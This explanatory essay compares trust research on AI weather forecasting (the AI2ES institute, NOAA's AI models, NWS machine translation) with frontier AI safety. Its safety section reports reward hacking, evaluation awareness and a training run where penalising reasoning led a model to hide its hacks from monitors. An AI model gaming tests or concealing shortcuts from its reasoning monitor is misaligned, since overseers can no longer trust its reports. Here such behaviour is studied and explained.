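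The forecasters were generally open to AI if it helped them do their job. They worried that it would miss rare events because it had few examples to learn from, that colleagues would rely on it in situations it was not built for, and that it might eventually replace them. The researchers describe three overlapping phases in how forecasters assess a new product. They first learn what it is, then explore it away from live operations, and then watch how it performs in real time before deciding whether to use it. Some forecasters cared little about how a product worked as long as its output matched observations well.

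In 2021 the institute's researchers also surveyed 133 forecasters, researchers and students over five weeks at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, which focuses on severe weather. They asked participants which factors mattered in judging whether a product would be useful in their own forecasting, and whether the answers differed for machine learning and traditional products.

The 2024 study compared people's impressions of forecasts with measured performance. Participants rated seven-day forecasts from three AI weather models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2) and from NOAA's main physics model, the Global Forecast System (GFS). All the AI models started from the same GFS data. Participants judged the forecasts against the GFS analysis of the weather that followed, focusing on areas of severe weather. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on four. On average,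 the difference between those two was not statistically significant, and the other AI models did worse.

Participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored best on objective measures. The researchers think this was probably because its maps contained more realistic detail. The AI models' forecasts also changed more from one run to the next, which makes them harder to explain to the public. These preferences fit the institute's view that trustworthiness is the user's judgement and not simply a model's score, but they also show how that judgement can go wrong if people mistake realistic detail for accuracy.

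Participants in the 2024 study rated knowing the developers as the least important factor in their trust, and the other factors as about equally important. This is in some tension with the institute's 2023 review, which listed the people behind a model among the influences on trust. Participants were impressed by the AI models but thought they needed more work before operational use. They were judging the models of early 2024, and NOAA had AI models in operation less than two years later.

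Based on this work, a team that included McGovern and David Harrison, who has a post at NOAA's Storm Prediction Center, proposed a new way to develop forecasting tools. NOAA's procedures treat development as a straight line from research to operations, so returning to an earlier stage can look like failure. The proposed cycle makes such returns normal and bases a project's maturity on the goals it has met rather than the stage it has reached. Developers first learn how forecasters work, such as by shadowing a shift. Forecasters then say what a product must do and what they would like it to do, and ideally one or two of them stay with the project throughout. The two groups agree on a design, the developers build a version, and its evaluation produces new requirements for the next one.

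The proposal allows exceptions for research that challenges established practice, which may need a working prototype before forecasters get involved, and for cases where security rules limit collaboration. The proposal is a sensible response to what forecasters told the institute, and the testbeds brought these ideas directly to NOAA staff. However, there is no clear evidence that NOAA has replaced its existing procedures with the new cycle.

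### NOAA's AI weather models

In December 2025 NOAA made three global AI systems operational. AIGFS produces a single forecast, AIGEFS produces an ensemble, and HGEFS combines the AI ensemble with NOAA's physics ensemble. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that in early tests the AI ensemble gave useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the physics ensemble, and that the combined system consistently outperformed both.

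NOAA traces these systems to Project EAGLE, a joint effort by its research laboratories, its Earth Prediction Innovation Center and the NWS. Frolov, Wang and colleagues explain in *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances* that NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center started with Google DeepMind's GraphCast and retrained one version on NOAA's own analyses of past weather. For the ensemble, the center adjusted the original model using recent NOAA data and saved several versions during the process, which together supplied 31 members. Both approaches predicted the tracks of Atlantic cyclones better than the GFS but made the storms too weak.

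AI2ES doesn't appear in this account. The nearest connection is a paper that Frolov and colleagues cite, *Accelerating Community-Wide Evaluation of AI Models for Global Weather Prediction* (Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2025). Private companies had built most of the new models, and meteorologists had little access to the output, so Radford's team created two public resources to provide it. Imme Ebert-Uphoff was one of the institute's leading researchers, but her co-authorship doesn't make the resources an AI2ES product. The institute also funded a study of GraphCast's rainfall errors, which is useful to anyone working with models derived from GraphCast but isn't evidence that the institute influenced NOAA's decision to adopt them.

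The Hurricane Center moved to AI just as fast. It signed a research agreement with Google, and its staff worked directly with DeepMind on training data, verification and output formats. In 2025 it began using AI weather models from Google, NOAA and ECMWF in its forecasting. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning and building trust in the new tools. Forecasters tested the models first and began to use them as they gained experience.

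This approach closely resembles the phases AI2ES researchers had found in their interviews. But Hogsett attributes it to the centre's decades of experience with new tools, and the institute was describing how forecasters already behaved. The resemblance suggests that the researchers understood forecasters well, not that forecasters followed their advice.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of the season so far in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, ahead of the Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Hogsett had maintained earlier in the year that the official forecast was more skilful than any single model. In October 2026 the DeepMind model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models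 first showed it heading for Louisiana. It was less accurate than the centre's blended forecast on the storm's strength, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Forecasters have come to rely on the model without knowing why it works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". This discomfort suggests that people want the explanation methods that AI2ES had put much of its effort into. Forecasters adopted the model anyway, and its strong record and their direct experience with it seem to have mattered more than an explanation, as some of the forecasters in the institute's interviews had said they would.

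A grant to prepare the Hurricane Center's testbed for AI is more directly linked to AI2ES. NOAA set up the Hurricane and Ocean Testbed in 2021 but did not design it for AI models, so many AI researchers had no way to try their work under forecasting conditions. CIRA's *NSF AI-Ready Testbed for Tropical Cyclones* describes a planning project led by Kate Musgrave and co-led by Ebert-Uphoff, with partners at NCAR and the Hurricane Center. The project runs from August 2025 to July 2027. The team brings in guest AI researchers, is developing a series of tests for their models, and will write a plan for expanding the testbed. It also collaborates with Google DeepMind.

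NSF is paying for this project under a separate award, which began the same summer the agency declined to renew AI2ES. The project continues the institute's combination of AI, weather and risk communication, with some of the same people and organisations. For now its main product will be a plan, and NOAA would still have to find the money to build the expanded testbed.

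## How does its idea of trust compare with the safety of general-purpose AI?

Researchers in AI2ES and frontier AI safety both study when people should rely on an AI system, but the systems they study fail in different ways. A hail model can give a wrong forecast. A general-purpose model can also give wrong answers, but it might also help a user do harm, or pursue an aim nobody gave it while appearing to do its job.

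| | AI2ES weather models | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Predicts one quantity or a few, such as hail size or the position of a front | Answers questions, writes software and acts on many kinds of task |
| How it fails | Misses rare events and repeats biases in its data | The same, plus deception, misuse and pursuit of unintended aims |
| How people detect failure | They compare forecasts with the weather that follows | They run tests, monitor use and read the model's written reasoning |
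| Who judges | Forecasters and other professional users | Developers, outside testers, governments and the public |

### What the systems do and how they fail

FrontFinder and TCANE each make one kind of prediction. Any harm they do usually depends on a person reading the output and acting on it, so it made sense for the institute to study that person. AI assistants can act more directly. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant's agency as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions towards a user's general goal, without the user specifying each step. For example, it might organise a birthday party and pay for the venue from the user's bank account. If it can't do one of those steps safely, it may cause damage before the user notices.

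Weather models typically fail on rare events, and the institute studied this problem mathematically. McGovern and colleagues report a 2021 proof by Diochnos and Trafalis about algorithms that, with high probability, learn a model with a low error rate. For rare events such as tornadoes, a low error rate isn't enough. The proof shows that developers can extend any such algorithm so that its model finds most of the real events and raises few false alarms, while the algorithm stays efficient.

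Frontier developers also have to look for kinds of failure that have no close counterpart in a model that draws weather fronts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses whether people could misuse the model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and whether its developers could lose control of it. It also covers specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend.

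### Detecting failure

Weather forecasters can score a two-day forecast two days later, and can do so thousands of times. The resulting record has gaps, such as tornadoes that radar can't see. But a forecasting model doesn't behave differently because someone is scoring it, so its record is a fair guide to how it will do in similar weather.

Many of a general-purpose model's tasks have no later observation to show whether it did them well, and the model may respond differently if a prompt looks like a test. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an Alignment Forum post by Google DeepMind safety researchers, describes how they measure such behaviour. They use an "autorater", itself an AI model, to judge how often the model was aware that it was being evaluated. In another test, the model has to optimise an algorithm against a timing script that it can't edit, and an autorater counts how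 often it cheats. The researchers also ran autoraters on the model's responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts, but warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms, which makes this a much weaker check than comparing a rainfall forecast with a rain gauge.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which may reveal a plan to cheat. A Google training result from October 2026 shows how this evidence can become misleading. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

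Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report. Terms related to reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks in a batch at the start, about 11 of them silently. If hacking rose in line with its signs, the model would hack 126 tasks in a similar batch at the end, about 46 of them silently. These numbers are only illustrative because the signs are indirect, but a monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

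Training favours whatever avoids the penalty, and leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning avoids it just as well as not taking the shortcut, so the model need not have intended to hide anything. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

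They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Readers have to ask whether the model treated the tests as real. In Google's report, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a check for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, which weather verification does not need.

Testers can also miss a problem because nobody has built a test for it. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what appears in its written reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this control did not yet exist.

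### Problems the two fields share

In both fields, a score can improve without the system getting better at what people need. GraphCast predicted light, spread-out rain, which gave it a good average error but made it less useful for flood warnings. Similarly, a model can cheat to get a good time on a coding test without writing a better algorithm. McGovern and colleagues argue that evaluators should check not only a model's accuracy at each point on a map, but also whether it captures extremes and whether its predicted fields are consistent with one another. The weather fault is easier to deal with because a meteorologist can see it on a map.

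Explanations can also mislead in both fields. The institute's benchmarks could score heatmaps because the researchers had built problems with known answers. Nobody has such answers for checking a general-purpose model's written reasoning, so Google had to infer silent hacking from the solutions. Explanations also don't reliably increase trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which explanations often reduced it. Trust should fall when an explanation exposes an error, but people sometimes trust a system more merely because it appears to explain itself.

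Corrupted training data is another common concern. Flansburg and Diochnos, two researchers whose work McGovern and colleagues include in the institute's overview, studied wind prediction with randomly corrupted data in 2022. They tested a standard technique called L1 regularisation, which in its usual form for regression trains a model to minimise:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first part adds up the squared differences between the true values y and the predictions ŷ. The second adds a penalty for the size of each weight w, which sets how strongly an input affects the prediction. λ controls the size of the penalty. If an input helps only a little, using it adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so its weight tends to fall to zero. The model then has fewer ways to fit the corrupted data. The technique proved an effective defence against certain attacks on the training data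 of regression models.

This result is narrow and would not solve some of the data problems of general-purpose AI. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant fine-tuned on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illness. Its advice may sound convincing but be unsafe. The bad advice is part of the pattern the model is supposed to learn, so a penalty on fitting noise won't remove that advice.

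Users may over-rely on either kind of system, as forecasters feared their colleagues would. General-purpose assistants also influence users socially, because people tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent, and humanlike behaviour can offset poor reliability in how they judge a system. Bostrom and colleagues also found evidence that a humanlike appearance may slow the loss of trust when a system becomes less reliable, but they could not say whether this applies to professionals such as forecasters.

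### Machine translation at the National Weather Service

The US National Weather Service already uses language models for translation. About 68.8 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, and the agency's forecasters had been translating forecasts and warnings on top of their normal duties. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that the agency set up in 2021 to automate some of this work. The agency's partner, the company LILT, adapts language models to weather terms.

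The first pilot was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where bilingual forecasters edited the system's drafts and the model learned from their corrections. Translating a public advisory on a tropical cyclone used to take them 45 minutes to an hour. With the system, it took 10–15 minutes in 2022 and 5–7 minutes in 2023. The model's accuracy score rose from an estimated 65% before adaptation to 99%.

That score measures how closely the model's suggestions match the human editors' wording, which may not suit every reader. The San Juan forecasters had traditionally used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but the NWS found that Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise the word. A model that matched the editors' use of "tronada" could score well and still confuse some readers. The NWS changed the term to "tormenta" or "tormenta eléctrica" for its national model. LILT's linguists also removed more than 9,000 problems,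 such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms, from about 44,000 sentences of training data.

Later weather can show whether a warning was right, but a bilingual person has to check whether the translation conveyed it. In the pilot, forecasters had an hour to review and edit each translation before the system sent it out. But the programme also aims to automate translation fully for offices with no bilingual staff. Staff there could not judge the Spanish, and many readers could not compare it with the English, so both would have to rely on the agency's testing. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues include human oversight among the programme's ethical principles, and it matters most in these offices.

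The translation tool has a narrow task and raises few of the concerns about frontier models. But it shows a limit of the AI2ES definition, which offers little guidance on an agency's obligations to people who can't assess the system themselves.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

The main objection to the institute's definition is that a system can be trusted without deserving it. If trustworthiness is the user's judgement, it is hard to say that the user has judged wrongly. A persuasive chatbot that gives dangerous advice would be trustworthy to everyone it persuaded. Frontier safety researchers are particularly concerned with systems that seem safe but aren't, so they need a term that distinguishes deserving trust from being trusted.

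Most philosophers and psychologists make this distinction. Baltes and colleagues report that both disciplines treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing trusted. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute and for a person's perception of it. The AI2ES usage therefore has precedents, but "perceived trustworthiness" would be a clearer name for what the institute defined.

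*Trustworthy AI*, a philosophical paper, goes further and questions whether AI ethics should be organised around trust. It argues that, on one meaning of trust, encouraging people to trust AI is irresponsible because it promotes negligence about safety. On another, the goal makes no sense because it assumes that AI models have the social and mental capacities involved in human relationships.

The institute replies, following Wirz and colleagues, that its definition describes how users judge AI in practice. Bostrom and colleagues also consider deserved trust. Their workshop asked both how people judge trustworthiness and how developers can design systems that are more worthy of trust. Participants tended to treat these as separate questions, but Bostrom and colleagues argue that the answers should inform each other.

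The reply convincingly describes how forecasters behave, but it works less well as a definition because "worthy of trust" brings back the objective standard that the definition leaves out. This matters little in weather forecasting, where forecasts are checked against observed weather. A forecaster who overrates a hail model will eventually see it fail. Users of general-purpose AI often get no such correction, so they need a separate account of when trust is deserved.

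Manzini and colleagues offer an account of trust in AI assistants that requires both competence and alignment. An assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and be aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developers must be competent to build such a system and have suitable motives and commitments. An assistant that is excellent at booking holidays might still fail on alignment because it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user. The user probably wouldn't know this, although the developers would.

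They call trust justified if the user's evidence gives good reason for it, even if that evidence is wrong. Baltes and colleagues use forged performance reports to illustrate the difference between justified trust and trust that the system merits. Someone who believes the reports is justified in trusting the system, but the system doesn't merit that trust. Someone else may trust a system to the right degree by luck, without justification. A developer who knew only that suspicious words had disappeared in Google's training run would have been in much the same position as the reader of the forged reports.

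Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. Tests at the design stage can't cover every use, and new abilities may appear unexpectedly. They regard documentation as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof of it. All six authors worked at Google, which benefits if people trust its assistants, but they call for outside scrutiny of companies like it.

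Their two conditions resemble some of the institute's material. Bostrom and colleagues review research in which people judge risk managers by their competence, care, openness and honesty. But AI2ES mainly studied whether users perceive such qualities, while Manzini and colleagues ask whether users have good reason to. Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, suggest connecting these questions by studying how accurately people assess trustworthiness. On this approach, the institute's interviews show which cues forecasters use, and its comparison of forecasters' ratings with objective scores shows where those cues mislead them.

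### What safety research can miss about users

Safety work that ignores users can miss problems in how people use a system. Baltes and colleagues describe how too much trust leads people to use a system where it is unreliable, and too little leads them to neglect one that works. A developer could make an assistant much safer in laboratory tests without preventing either problem. Manzini and colleagues say that most safety evaluations focus on capabilities and technical components and overlook harms that arise when people interact with a system. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two major AI ethics conferences, all dealing substantially with trustworthiness, and reached a similar conclusion about that research.

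Unwarranted distrust can also do harm. If assistants come to provide tutoring or access to health care and government benefits, people who refuse to use them may fall behind. Manzini and colleagues expect such distrust to be more common among older people and in communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged.

Usage figures don't show how much people trust a system. Baltes and colleagues note that many developers use programming assistants while doubting their accuracy, yet some studies treat accepting the generated code as trust. Researchers have to ask users what they believe and watch what they do, as AI2ES did in its interviews and testbeds. Manzini and colleagues recommend similar methods for general-purpose assistants, including behavioural experiments, interviews and surveys.

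The institute's methods should transfer better than its findings. NWS forecasters have training, several competing sources of guidance and quick feedback on their mistakes. Someone who asks an assistant to manage their savings may have none of these.

Bostrom and colleagues come closest to the topic of AI alignment when they discuss people and AI working as a team. They say the person must be able to correct the system's picture of the situation, add constraints and change its goals. Frontier safety researchers would agree, but they also have to find out whether a model will accept the correction or only appear to.

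### Links between the fields

The institute's main papers show only slight direct links to frontier AI safety. Bostrom and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, as an example of growing interest in making AI interpretable, but the citation doesn't show that they collaborated. The 2023 review and the 2024 overview both list NSF as their funder, and the review's long list of author affiliations includes no frontier safety group. These papers are only part of the institute's record, so they can't rule out other links.

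Google works in both fields. It was a partner of AI2ES, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the general-purpose Gemini models and released a weather model, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026. This overlap would make it easier for ideas about trust to pass between the two fields, but it isn't evidence that AI2ES influenced Google's work on frontier safety.
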